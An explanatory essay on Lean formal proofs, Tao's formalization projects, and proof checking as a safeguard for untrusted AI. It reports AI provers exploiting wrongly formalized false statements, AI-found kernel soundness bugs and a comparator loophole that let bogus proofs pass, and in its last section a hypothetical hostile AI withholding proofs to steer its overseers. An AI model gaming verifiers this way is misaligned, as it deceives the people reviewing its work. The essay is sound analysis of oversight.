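# Humans state the theorem, machines prove it: a division of labor and what it leaves under human control

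## What a formal statement fixes and what a proof checker certifies

A proof assistant is software that lets people write definitions, statements and proofs as code and checks that each proof establishes its statement. Most recent work combining mathematics and AI uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. Writing proofs this way used to be very slow. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalize by his own account, The Indian Express reported in October 2026.

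AI systems can now write much of this code, and some mathematicians have proposed a division of labor in which people choose a theorem and state it formally, AI supplies a proof, and the computer checks it. Nobody would have to trust the AI, or even read what it wrote. Much then depends on the statement, which people still write, and on exactly what the check establishes.

### Reading a formal statement

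To illustrate their software, Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026), in *LeanArchitect*, build a small number system from scratch. One line of it shows the parts of a formal statement:

```
theorem MyNat.add_comm (a b : MyNat) : a + b = b + a
```

The word `theorem` introduces a claim that needs a proof. `MyNat.add_comm` is only a name, and it doesn't guarantee what the theorem claims, because an author can give any name to any claim. The bracket `(a b : MyNat)` introduces two arbitrary members of the type MyNat, so the claim covers every pair. Any conditions on a and b would also go here. The conclusion, that a + b equals b + a, comes after the colon that follows the bracket, and the proof comes after `:=`. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* describes the hypotheses as the inputs of a function, the conclusion as its return type, and the proof as its body.

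Definitions elsewhere in the file give the meanings of MyNat and +. A MyNat is either zero or the successor of another MyNat, and addition is defined by recursion on the second number: a + 0 is a, and a + (b + 1) is (a + b) + 1. If someone had instead defined + to return zero for every pair, the same line would still be true, and easier to prove, but it would have nothing to do with addition. A formal statement therefore includes the definitions it uses, and it is faithful when the line and those definitions together express the mathematics its author meant.

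A person may type each step of a proof, call a tactic (a small program that constructs proof steps), or give the job to a language model. In every case the output is a fully explicit object called the proof term, which a small program inside Lean called the kernel accepts or rejects. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe the design as a small trusted checker facing potentially untrusted search. Errors in a tactic or a model's output can waste time, but the kernel should reject any false proofs that result.

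New work in Lean normally builds on Mathlib, the main community library, instead of starting from zero and successor. Mathlib supplies definitions and theorems for much of undergraduate mathematics and a growing body of research mathematics. Lean also lets an author postpone a proof by writing `sorry` in its place. Lean then issues a warning but lets the rest of the file use the claim as if it had been proved. The addition example uses `sorry` in its proof of a + b = b + a, which goes by induction on b. The base case needs the lemma 0 + a = a, which is proved. The inductive step needs the lemma (a + 1) + b = (a + b) + 1, and both that lemma's proof and the step itself are still `sorry`. Splitting a target statement (here a + b = b + a) into intermediate statements that together imply it (here the two lemmas) is called a decomposition.

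Large projects keep such a plan in a blueprint, a readable outline of the proof whose steps link to formal statements in a dependency graph. The format began with Patrick Massot's tool leanblueprint. *Proof assistants (part 2)* (Watkins, 2025) describes a graph in which rectangles stand for definitions and ellipses for theorems or lemmas. Arrows run from each item to the items that depend on it, and items turn green once Lean has checked them. Zhu and colleagues envisage a workflow in which mathematicians write the exposition and Lean experts translate each definition and theorem into code, with `sorry` in place of the proofs, then fill the gaps. Each gap is a small, precisely stated task, so it is well suited to an AI prover.

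### One faithful statement and several unfaithful ones

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor. Mathlib contains a formal statement of it, which amounts to this once one unfolds the definitions:

```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
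```

The sign ∀ means "for all", → means "implies", and ℕ is the type of natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers begin at 0, so the three conditions "≠ 0" are needed to make a, b and c positive. *Proof Assistant Projects*, a collection of Lean code, includes another version that builds positivity into the type of a, b and c, along with a short proof that Mathlib's version implies it. Proving that two independently worded statements agree is a useful test of whether either is faithful, though both could contain the same mistake.

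Without the three conditions, the statement is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. No sound checker will accept a proof of it, and a competent prover will refute it in one line. Formal versions of open problems have contained similar errors, and a machine that settles such a version has not answered the intended question. Changing the exponent or the number system can also make the statement false. Mathlib's documentation notes that the claim fails for exponent 2, because 3² + 4² = 5², and over the real numbers for exponent 3, because 2 has a real cube root.

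An author can also make the statement too easy to prove. If the author keeps Mathlib's wording but adds the hypothesis n < 3, the new hypothesis contradicts n ≥ 3. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts a very short proof of a theorem that covers no cases. Readers may miss the contradiction when the conflicting assumptions are far apart. In the Lean community's chat forum, Rute (2025) mentioned inconsistent variables placed before a theorem as a simple way for an AI's proof to look believable when it isn't, and added that such tricks had so far been rare.

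A formal statement can be trivially true even when it contains no contradiction. Mathlib has a relaxed variant of Fermat's Last Theorem for general number systems, which permits solutions made of units (elements with a multiplicative inverse) and their common multiples. This variant is a sensible theorem over polynomials, but it is trivial over the rational numbers, where every nonzero element is a unit and so every solution is permitted.

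For anyone relying on the statement for oversight, an empty statement is a more worrying error than a false one. People tend to discover that a statement is false, because proof attempts fail or someone finds a counterexample, but a proof checker accepts a proof of an empty statement just as it accepts a proof of a real theorem.

### What acceptance certifies

When the kernel accepts a proof, it certifies that the statement, under the given definitions, follows from the axioms used. Lean's official guide to validating proofs names three standard axioms: equivalent propositions are equal, the axiom of choice holds, and related elements become equal in a quotient. If a proof uses any other axiom, the theorem depends on that assumption too.

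This certificate does not establish whether the statement is faithful to the intended claim, relevant to the question someone had, or important. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, made this point to The Indian Express using the "junk" theorems that Lean accepts. A well-known one is 1/0 = 0, which holds in Mathlib by convention because every division must return a value.

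The certificate does not cover the paper that comes with a formal proof either. The newspaper also reported on a preprint arguing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes result did not match the argument in the paper. If the preprint is right, the formal theorem may still stand, but nobody has machine-checked the argument people will read in the paper.

### What a person still has to read or trust

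Someone who wants to rely on an accepted proof has to read the target statement and the definitions it depends on, check the axioms, and trust the kernel. How much care this takes depends on where the proof came from. Lean's guide distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may mislead the reader or exploit bugs, and it classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This need not imply intent, since a search optimized only for acceptance may find a flaw in the checker instead of a proof.

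Lean's everyday tools are nearly enough for checking honest work. Two blue check marks beside a theorem in the editor mean that the kernel accepted its proof, but they appear even when a lemma it depends on still rests on a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals this, because Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom and lists it. lean4checker replays the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches code that added a theorem without a check. None of these tools is enough against hostile code that changes how Lean interprets the target statement.

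Lean's *Comparator* deals with that problem by comparing two files. A person writes the challenge file, which contains the target statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The other party supplies a solution file with the same statement and a purported proof. The tool builds both inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain hostile code. It then checks that every declaration used in the target statement is the same in both files and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and it replays the solution through the kernel. The result is reliable only if the person controls the challenge file and everything it imports, and no code escapes the sandbox.

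This mostly saves reading. A solution may contain thousands of new lemmas and definitions, but if the target statement does not mention them, it does not matter whether they match the informal mathematics, because the kernel accepts the proof only if it establishes the target. When Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, a comparator matched the result to Mathlib's statement, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. That statement is easy to check because it needs little beyond whole numbers, powers and inequality. Other theorems depend on many layers of definitions, and someone has to read the ones that Mathlib does not already contain.

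The challenge also has to be complete. Comparator lets a challenge leave a definition open for the solver to fill in, and the tool's documentation shows how that can go wrong. Suppose the challenge asks for a proposition P and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to P, in the hope that the solver will answer "true" or "false". The solver can set P to the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the equivalence trivial to prove, and pass every automatic check. The documentation therefore requires a further verifier, possibly a human one, for every challenge with an open definition.

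The user must still trust the kernel, or check the proof with another program. Lean can export proofs for this purpose (de Moura, 2026, *The State of Lean*), and anyone may write such a checker. Lean (2026) lists several, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Lean supports proofs about programs, so lean4lean's developers could verify parts of it, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work exposed a soundness bug. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test bench, scores about three dozen checkers on a common suite. In a late-2026 round, the official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs, while some other checkers accepted a few. Comparator can run nanoda alongside the official kernel, so that its user needs only one of the two to be correct.

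### The soundness bugs of 2026

A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Since any statement follows from a false one, one such bug is enough to "prove" any theorem. Lean's developers fixed at least five soundness bugs between July and September 2026.

Patrick Hulin found a flaw in Lean with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on July 22, and it did not affect people who used comparator (Lean, 2026). On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in arithmetic, that contained no `sorry`. The flaw behind it was more serious because it could also get past comparator. Version 4.32.2 fixed it on July 28 (Lean, 2026).

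The Collatz file also passed a second kernel, nanoda, at first. According to a postmortem by Lean's developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that copy of nanoda was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its maintainers had just fixed. A current copy would have rejected the file. lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel because its developers had ported that part of the code. A second kernel therefore protects only to the extent that it is independent of the first. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after they received the report.

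Lean (2026) released version 4.34.0 on September 14, fixing three more bugs that allowed false proofs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found and reported all three using the company's internal models. The checker nanoda caught the exploits of one bug but accepted a false proof based on another. lean4lean probably rejects that proof. The third bug was in Lean's runtime and did not affect kernels that don't use it.

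The security firm Trail of Bits found a flaw outside the kernel, in a low-level Lean function that extracts part of a string. The function's compiled code did not always match its logical definition. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a spurious proof with blue check marks beside it. The proof's list of axioms reveals the problem because it includes an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. Lean's contributors finished fixing the flaw five days after the report.

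All the kernel bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they are poor evidence against ordinary formal mathematics. They matter more for AI provers because AI systems helped find all five, and a system that can find such a flaw can in principle submit a proof that uses it. Running comparator with two current kernels removes most, but not all, of that risk, since one of the September bugs got past both of the kernels comparator supports.

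### Six decisions

Before and after the kernel does its work, somebody has to make choices that it never sees. Six decisions go into a piece of formal mathematics, and different people or systems may make each of them:

1. Choosing the question: picking the theorem or problem that deserves the effort.
2. Writing its formal statement: putting the question into code, with every definition it needs.
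3. Choosing the intermediate statements: picking the lemmas, and any new definitions, through which the proof will run.
4. Ordering the work: settling what to attempt next and what to drop.
5. Proving: producing the code that the kernel checks.
6. Accepting the result: judging that the finished theorem answers the question, which takes more than the kernel's approval.

A comparator checks that a prover has proved the exact formal statement it was given, which automates much of the work of deciding whether to accept a proof. It does not restrict which lemmas the prover uses or the order in which it works, provided the target theorem follows. Unless people reserve those choices for themselves, whoever or whatever runs the proof search will make them.

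## Tao's formalization projects and the division of labor he proposed

Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has led three large formalization projects in which people kept most of these choices and delegated the proving. Volunteers wrote the proofs in 2023. In a project he launched in 2024, search software settled most of the questions, and by June 2026 AI systems were reportedly completing tasks that Tao had posted for volunteers. The division of labor he proposes began as one between people and comes largely from his experience running these projects.

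Tao had been thinking about large collaborations for much longer. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), he predicted on a panel in November 2014 that mathematicians might one day work on projects with hundreds of others, and that computers might check the results in place of human referees. The Polymath projects had tried open collaboration through blogs and wikis, and Tao counts both them and the later formalization projects as community-scale mathematics. Trust was one obstacle to working at this scale. In a 2024 Scientific American interview, *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, he said that five is usually the maximum number of collaborators because it is hard to work with strangers unless you can check their work line by line. Lean does that checking, so he could accept proofs from people he had never met.

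### Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa, 2023

The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, or PFR, is about sets that grow very little under addition. Let A be a set of strings of n bits, added bit by bit without carrying, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two strings in A. For most sets, A + A is far larger than A, but if A is a subgroup, which here means a nonempty set closed under addition, A + A is no larger than A. The conjecture says that if A + A has at most K times as many elements as A, then A can be covered by shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than A, and the number of copies needed is at most a polynomial in K. Tao and three coauthors proved this in November 2023, with a bound of 2K¹² copies.

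On November 13, in *Blueprint for Lean 4*, Tao (2023) told the Lean forum he was thinking of formalizing the new paper, partly to show off the collaborative side of formalization. His previous project had been mostly solo. On December 5, in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, Tao (2023) announced that Lean had proved the target statement with no `sorry` left. The project took about three weeks and involved more than 20 people. Tao estimated that he had written about 5% of the code. He had spent most of his time organizing the blueprint and coordinating contributors, which he hadn't expected.

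The blueprint let volunteers work in parallel. Tao wrote it before most of the Lean code existed, borrowing heavily from the paper, and broke the proof into short lemmas. A volunteer could claim a lemma, prove it using earlier lemmas, even those still marked `sorry`, and submit the proof. An automated build then compiled the submission with the rest of the project, so any change that broke other files was caught before it was merged. Once no `sorry` remained, Lean's kernel had checked the entire proof.

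The volunteer therefore did not need to know what the lemma was for. In a post during the project, Tao (2023) called this "decoupling". People could prove a lemma "without necessarily fully understanding the global proof structure", mathematicians who did understand it could improve the blueprint without knowing Lean, and Lean experts could tune the definitions without knowing the field. Rémy Degenne, for example, wrote more than 5,000 lines, and by his own account none of them dealt with the main part of the paper. They all concerned entropy, a measure of randomness that the paper reviews in an appendix and uses throughout.

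All this made the blueprint hard to write. Floris van Doorn, one of the formalizers, said in Tao's thread that it isn't easy to write a proof in such detail that an outsider can formalize one lemma without its context. Tao came to think of the blueprint as a kind of pseudocode for Lean that people compile. Some of its lemmas lacked standard hypotheses such as measurability (a technical condition in probability theory), and its dependency graph was not always right, but contributors could fix these errors easily. The original paper turned out to have only very minor typos.

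Tao and his coauthors had thus chosen the mathematics of the lemmas, but it is less clear who typed each one in Lean. Tao wrote some of the formal statements himself, and he said afterwards that the leader of such a project probably has to be able to state lemmas in Lean, if not prove them. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, was also drafting formal statements already in 2023, though only by copying the pattern of a line that Tao had just written. Once he had stated an estimate for one quantity, Copilot could formalize the matching estimate for a similar quantity.

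PFR was a favorable case. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who posts as xenaproject, was impressed by how Tao had used the blueprint to turn a complex proof into a series of simple lemmas, and thought the project was further evidence that people could now formalize much of modern combinatorics in real time. But he limited the claim to combinatorics. xenaproject (2023) wrote that even *stating* the main theorems of recent papers by two number theorists in his department would be an extremely long project. The PFR statement needs only finite sets, sums and subgroups, so a person can read it and see that it is faithful. Where the definitions alone would take years to write, people can't easily keep control of the statement by writing it themselves. Johan Commelin, another Lean user, also doubted that Tao's experience would carry over, since volunteers had come partly because the project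 was so high-profile.

### Equational Theories, 2024 onward

The Equational Theories Project concerns magmas. A magma is a set with one operation, written ◇, that takes two elements and returns an element of the set. The operation need not obey any rule. An equational law is a rule it might obey, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x (commutativity) or x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z (associativity). Each question in the project is whether every magma that satisfies one law also satisfies another, and nobody wrote out these questions individually.

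The project covered the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, not counting trivial variants. The goal was to determine whether each law implies each of the others, which gave 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 implications to prove or refute. The participants settled every one and checked the answers in Lean, as they report in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025).

Many of the questions are easy. If an implication is true, a proof may consist of substituting terms into the first law until it yields the second. If it is false, one counterexample is enough. Take three elements called rock, paper and scissors, and let x ◇ y be whichever of the two wins, with x ◇ x = x. The order of x and y makes no difference, so this magma is commutative. It is not associative, because (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors = paper ◇ scissors = scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) = rock ◇ scissors = rock.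 Commutativity therefore does not imply associativity.

A single table like this can settle many implications at once. If a magma satisfies m of the 4,694 laws and fails the rest, it refutes every implication from a law it satisfies to a law it fails. That makes m × (4,694 − m) implications, or almost 3.7 million when m = 1,000. Proved implications also yield new ones, because if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Software could therefore settle most of the implications by searching small tables and simple rewritings. Tan (2026) notes in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* that participants also used older automated provers such as Vampire and translated their output into Lean. Language models had only a secondary role in this.

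People chose the family of laws, built the tools that fed results into Lean, and worked on the cases the software could not settle. For some of these cases, they invented new ways of constructing magmas and then had to verify the constructions in Lean, like every other result. As the list of open implications shrank, people also decided which ones were worth working on.

People could check the 22 million formal statements without reading each one, because they all follow one pattern in which only the two laws change. Someone who has read the definition of a magma, the rule for listing the laws and that pattern has in effect checked them all. A mistake in the pattern would have corrupted every statement, but it would also have shown up quickly in cases whose answers algebraists already knew, such as commutativity and associativity. The choice of question was less specific than it was for PFR,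 however. Tao picked the PFR theorem because he cared about it, while in 2024 people chose a whole space of questions and had no reason to look at most of them individually.

### Explicit analytic number theory, 2026

The Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network returned to published theorems and human-written lemmas, but with AI systems among the provers. It covers estimates about prime numbers in which every constant has a definite value. Let θ(x) be the sum of the logarithms of the primes up to x. By the prime number theorem, θ(x) is close to x when x is large. In an explicit version from a 2022 paper by Fiori, Kadiri and Swidinsky, the two differ by at most 5.9651 × 10⁻⁷ times x whenever x is at least e³⁰, or about ten trillion.

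Papers in this field rely on numerical bounds from earlier papers. Results about the Riemann zeta function give bounds on basic sums over primes, which give bounds on θ(x) or on gaps between primes, which give theorems about whole numbers. One arithmetic slip can make every later bound untrustworthy, according to the project's official description, *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network*, from IPAM, a mathematics institute at UCLA. The plan is to formalize many of these papers in one repository and then have AI recompute the later constants when an earlier one improves. Tao calls the result a "living spreadsheet".

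The organizers chose this subject because they thought people would lose little by handing it over to AI. IPAM describes the calculations as extremely tedious and says that, unlike more conceptual arguments, they do not give their authors valuable insight or new techniques. In his slides for a May talk, *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (2026), Tao added that the work was unlikely to compete with existing human-led projects, so he could use more AI than would otherwise be advisable. Math Inc., a company that develops autoformalization software, sponsors the project.

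In its first weeks the project ran much like PFR. Tao described a soft launch on January 7, before the system for assigning tasks was ready (Tao, 2026, *Update on tertiary estimate projects*). He split papers into numbered tasks, and volunteers claimed them. On February 8, for example, he posted 14 tasks that together lead from bounds on θ(x) to a guarantee of at least one prime in certain short intervals (Tao, 2026, *New miniproject*). Volunteers could use AI, and Tao opened a discussion about how they should disclose this when they submitted a proof (Tao, 2026, *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs*).

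AI still needed a good deal of help that winter. On January 24, the project had one unclaimed task left to complete its proof of Erdős problem 392, which concerns ways of factorizing n!, the product of the whole numbers up to n. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich took the task, and on February 23 he reported in *Personal log* (Tao, 2026) that the problem was done. Off-by-one errors had forced changes throughout the proof. He had set Claude and GPT against each other, but neither made progress until he worked through the argument himself. He estimated that the final proof of about 700 lines was a third human, a third Claude and a third GPT.

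In another example from the same log, a person chose the method and an AI wrote the draft. Several tasks needed a version of integration by parts that Mathlib lacked, one covering the broad class of functions of bounded variation. Sébastien Gouëzel was building a general theory for Mathlib, but it would take time, so Harald Helfgott decided to use the older Riemann–Stieltjes integral as a stopgap. He followed the textbooks and had the AI prover Aristotle write a first draft. He argued that this would do no harm because the results he needed generally do not mention that integral in their statements. He was right about correctness, but the choice affects how easily others can build on the code.

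### False statements in the network

The network contains many published results as formal statements with the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof, so that people can use them before anyone has formalized the papers behind them. One of its early theorems determines when the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, n has a larger sum of divisors than every smaller number. This happens for n up to 70, for three further ranges, and never after n = 172. Lean has verified the theorem, but the proof assumes a 2018 estimate by Pierre Dusart. In January Tao said that the project had entered only the statements from Dusart's paper and was very far from being able to prove them. He had also heard that the paper contained minor errors, though as far as he knew its final results were essentially right.

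If someone copies such a statement wrongly, a prover can exploit the mistake. Suppose a contributor entered the bound on θ(x) above but forgot the condition that x is at least e³⁰. There are no primes up to 1, so θ(1) = 0, and the bound would imply that 1 is at most 0.0000006. A prover can derive any theorem from that false bound. Lean would not flag the exploit, because legitimate results in the network also depend on unproved statements, and Lean's list of axioms gives every `sorry` the same name.

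According to Tao's slides, AI autoformalizers were very useful, but they often exploited statements from the literature that were false because someone had formalized them wrongly. Human reviewers usually noticed at once because the proof was suspiciously easy. In a few cases they noticed only later, when other difficult results also became mysteriously easy to prove. The tools could also help find these errors, since they were good at spotting statements with simple counterexamples. Tao's group tried using them to search the whole repository, with reasonable success, but he described the searches as far from comprehensive.

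I think this is the most useful evidence from Tao's projects about oversight through statements. A false assumption anywhere in the imported material was enough to make the result worthless, even if the target statement was correct. When someone caught the problem, it was usually because a mathematician had a sense of how hard the proof should be, which Lean does not supply.

Sometimes people changed the statements on purpose. Many printed tables in this literature were computed with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and Tao's contributors found that the last digit was often wrong. They now add a safety margin to each table, loosening its bounds by a factor such as 1.01, and the margins grow slowly along the chain of results. They had to consult the original authors about a few other errors, and some errors left the final theorem slightly weaker than the published one. In such cases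 a person has to decide whether the new statement is close enough to the old one to serve its purpose.

### The report of June 2026

By June the proving seems to have sped up sharply. The best available account is a commentary, *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, which describes Tao's June 21 post on the social network Mathstodon. According to the commentary, over the previous few weeks AI had finished almost every formalization task he issued in the project within hours. A few weeks before that, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks to claim and finish such tasks.

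Besides being second-hand, the comparison needs some care because the "weeks" include the time a task spent waiting for someone to take it. Volunteers had also been quick at times. On January 9, in *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2*, Tao (2026) marveled at an immense amount of progress in just over 24 hours. But Kontorovich's month on problem 392 fits the slower figure, and Tao posts the tasks himself, so he is well placed to notice when they stop piling up. The tasks also came from published papers, so the AI systems had to formalize known arguments, not find new ones.

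According to the same commentary, the AI-written proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones, contained redundant code, and often worked at the wrong level of abstraction. Reading and organizing them had become the new bottleneck. As an example of the abstraction problem, the commentary cites an expert's review of a theorem in algebraic geometry that Claude Code had formalized elsewhere. The AI had proved only that if A is zero then B is zero, when the natural lemma was that A equals B. The weaker result was enough for the theorem but of little use for anything else.

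How much this matters depends on what the proof is for. In his slides, Tao ranks formal proofs at four levels of quality, from curated "canonical" proofs such as Mathlib's, through publication and prototype level, down to a "bare proof", which shows that a theorem is true but has no regulated structure. He places the network at prototype level, where speed matters more than elegance. The contributors hope to raise some of it to a higher level, and Chebyshev's classical theorems on the primes are already in Mathlib. Jeremy Tan, who formalized a disproof in number theory without help from language models, is more critical. He complains that people on LLM-assisted projects care only that their target theorems are true, and he calls their code "write-only".

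I worry about review, because the project's main defense against false assumptions depends on people reading the proofs, and reading may now be the bottleneck. In May, people caught exploited errors mainly because a proof looked too easy. That is simple to see in ten lines, but much harder in several hundred lines of redundant code when several more such proofs arrive the same day. I have not seen evidence that more errors got through after June.

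Here is how the six decisions fell in the three projects.

| Decision | PFR, 2023 | Equational Theories, from 2024 | Explicit number theory, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Tao | People chose a family of laws | Tao and colleagues chose the papers |
| Writing its formal statement | Tao and other contributors, with some help from Copilot | Software, from a pattern people wrote | Mostly people, working from published papers |
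| Choosing intermediate statements | Tao, in the blueprint | Search software; people in the hard cases | Tao, when he split papers into tasks; volunteers and AI within a task |
| Ordering the work | Tao listed tasks and volunteers picked | Participants | Tao posted tasks and volunteers picked |
| Proving | Volunteers | Mostly search software; people in the hard cases | Volunteers with AI, then mostly AI |
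| Accepting the result | Lean and the maintainers | Lean and the maintainers | Lean and human reviewers |

Proving shifted most completely from humans to machines. The choice of intermediate statements also shifted, but less visibly. Tao still decided what each task in the number theory network should establish, but an AI that finishes a task in several hundred lines has presumably made many small choices itself. Later projects went further and let AI draft the statements themselves.

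### Tao's proposal and his predictions

Tao told Scientific American "It's a division of labor" when describing how people could share a big mathematical task. Some would split it into smaller pieces, others would turn the pieces into formal proofs, and only the second group would need to program. He extended this idea to AI, expecting mathematicians to direct systems that would prove theorems by the hundreds or thousands. He imagined "project manager mathematicians" who would break up complicated projects and delegate the parts without understanding all of the mathematics. Others would specialize in training AI or making its proofs readable.

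By June 2026 Tao had made the argument more general, as reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*. Mathematicians have always had to do everything themselves, from framing a problem to writing up the solution, and he argued that AI together with formal verification could let them specialize. But he said the amount of automation one can usefully apply before the output turns into slop is "roughly proportionate to how stringent your verification is."

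This is a rule of thumb that nobody has measured, but it fits what happened in his projects. Lean checks proofs very strictly, and automation went furthest in proving. Nothing comparably strict checks whether a formal statement is faithful to the paper it came from, and the autoformalizers caused trouble there. Lean also doesn't check whether a lemma is useful to anyone else, and a common complaint about the June proofs was that their lemmas weren't. The rule implies that people should hand over proofs much sooner than statements or definitions, even if AI writes all three equally well.

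Some of Tao's statements were predictions, and the dates for several have arrived. In 2023 he expected that AI of 2026, properly used, would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research, according to AI Beat's *the 2026 prediction* (2026). In the 2024 interview he was more modest, saying that within three years a mathematician might hand an AI a single step that seemed true but resisted proof. He could also imagine 20 people and a number of AIs each proving small parts of a big theorem, but he thought this would not be possible for many years.

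In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), he described 2025 as the year "when AI really started being useful for many different tasks". The number theory network was already much like the collaboration he had expected to be many years away, except that it worked from known proofs. So he seems to have been too cautious about how soon AI could take over small proofs. It is less clear whether AI was a trustworthy co-author. The software is useful even though it often proves its assigned lemma from a false assumption, but a human coauthor who did that would soon lose the others' trust.

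In a 2026 post about the Erdős problems, Tao described a growing "impedance mismatch" between generating proofs, verifying them and digesting them. He had partly foreseen this in 2024, when he predicted that a whole industry of people would extract insight from AI proofs that initially have none. In the number theory project, Lean does most of the verifying, so the bottleneck appears at the digesting stage.

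The day after the PFR project was finished, Siddhartha Gadgil suggested that blueprints would be a good format for GPT-4 to write. Tao replied that AI could translate in stages, from English to blueprint and from blueprint to Lean, with some mix of people and formal verifiers supervising. He thought this was much more feasible than going straight from English to Lean. Two AI researchers, Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy, had told the Scientific American interviewer that within two or three years machines would be better than any human at finding proofs. Tao thought this timetable "maybe a little bit aggressive". Even if AI could do today's mathematics, he expected people to move to a higher type of mathematics and keep directing the work, "at least for now".

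The claim that people will keep directing the work is the part of Tao's proposal that these projects test least. He set up all three with people in charge, and no one tried letting an AI choose the papers or write the blueprint. In 2024, he gave a specific reason to think that people would keep doing the decomposition for a while. Attacking an unsolved conjecture requires breaking it into smaller pieces, those pieces can easily turn out to be harder than the original, and AI had shown no sign of being better at this than humans. This argument relied on what AI could do at the time, so it holds only until a prover learns to choose good lemmas for itself. Tao returned to the roles of people and machines in an October 2026 lecture, "Math 2.0".

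## The same arrangement proposed as a safeguard for powerful AI

Tao used Lean so that he could work with strangers. Some AI safety researchers want to use a proof checker in a harder case, with an AI that is better at mathematics than its overseers and may be trying to mislead them. Human reviewers can miss a flaw in such a system's reasoning, and testing its behavior covers only the cases tried. If the AI supplies a formal proof, the checker verifies each step, so people can read only the statement, however long or strange the proof is.

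This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people need to understand that code and the statement being proved, but not the AI or its proof. Stating theorems might therefore count as oversight, since whoever chooses the statement decides what the AI's work can establish. The checking code can also be wrong, as Lean's kernel bugs of 2026 showed.

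### The provability oracle

The purest version of the idea is a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. It appears in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, which he wrote with others for the explanatory website Arbital. The title refers to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard list of axioms for mathematics. The piece is a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways it could do harm.

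Alice proposes isolating the machine, limiting its answers to a few bits, and asking it which of two policies is better for getting the world safely through the development of AI. Bob objects that people can't check the answer, so a hostile AI could use even that to steer events. In Alice's last version, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI submits a proof in ZF to a verifier. People see only the verifier's output, which is 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Bob agrees that this might work.

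The policy question and the theorem question can both have one-bit answers, but if the AI is untrustworthy, people can trust only the answer to the theorem question. If the verifier outputs 1, ZF proves the theorem, whatever the AI was trying to achieve. This assumes that the isolation holds, the verifier is sound, and people chose a statement they understood without the AI's help.

A 0 is much less informative. The statement may be false, ZF may not settle it, the proof may have been too hard to find, or the AI may have found a proof and withheld it. A hostile prover can therefore choose only whether to reveal each proof it finds. If people asked it about a hundred provable theorems, it could decide which of them people learn are provable. That gives it some influence, though far less than an AI has when it writes the plans.

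People still choose the questions, state them formally and decide their order. The AI picks every intermediate statement, and no person reads them. People lose nothing by this here, because they only want to know whether the theorem follows.

Bob's remaining objection is that the box is useless. When Alice proposes asking it whether ZF proves the Riemann hypothesis, he asks how that would save the world. He says that once MIRI knew exactly which theorem it wanted, it had hardly ever taken more than about seven days to find out whether the theorem was provable. If the box had been available from the start, he argues, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's would be ahead by a week or a month, because "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them."

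Alice then suggests letting the machine propose theorems as well. Bob likes this less, because an AI that outlines a framework for building other AIs, and proves things about it, has many ways to influence them. It could slip in a dangerous idea even if every theorem it states is true. The verifier does the same job as before, but people no longer choose the question, which is where the safety came from.

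Bob sets a very high bar for usefulness, and he concedes that the box could do a great deal for mathematics. Some theorems outside pure mathematics are useful too. Once someone has defined a programming language precisely, "this program never reads memory that it shouldn't" is a theorem about the program. But people who want secure software usually want the AI to write the program too, and then the AI gives them much more than one bit.

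### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 researchers, accept that larger output and try to make the statement strong enough to cover it. They call their family of designs guaranteed safe AI. An AI may propose a program, a plan or a way of controlling a machine, and a verifier must approve the proposal before it affects anything. The approval needs three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
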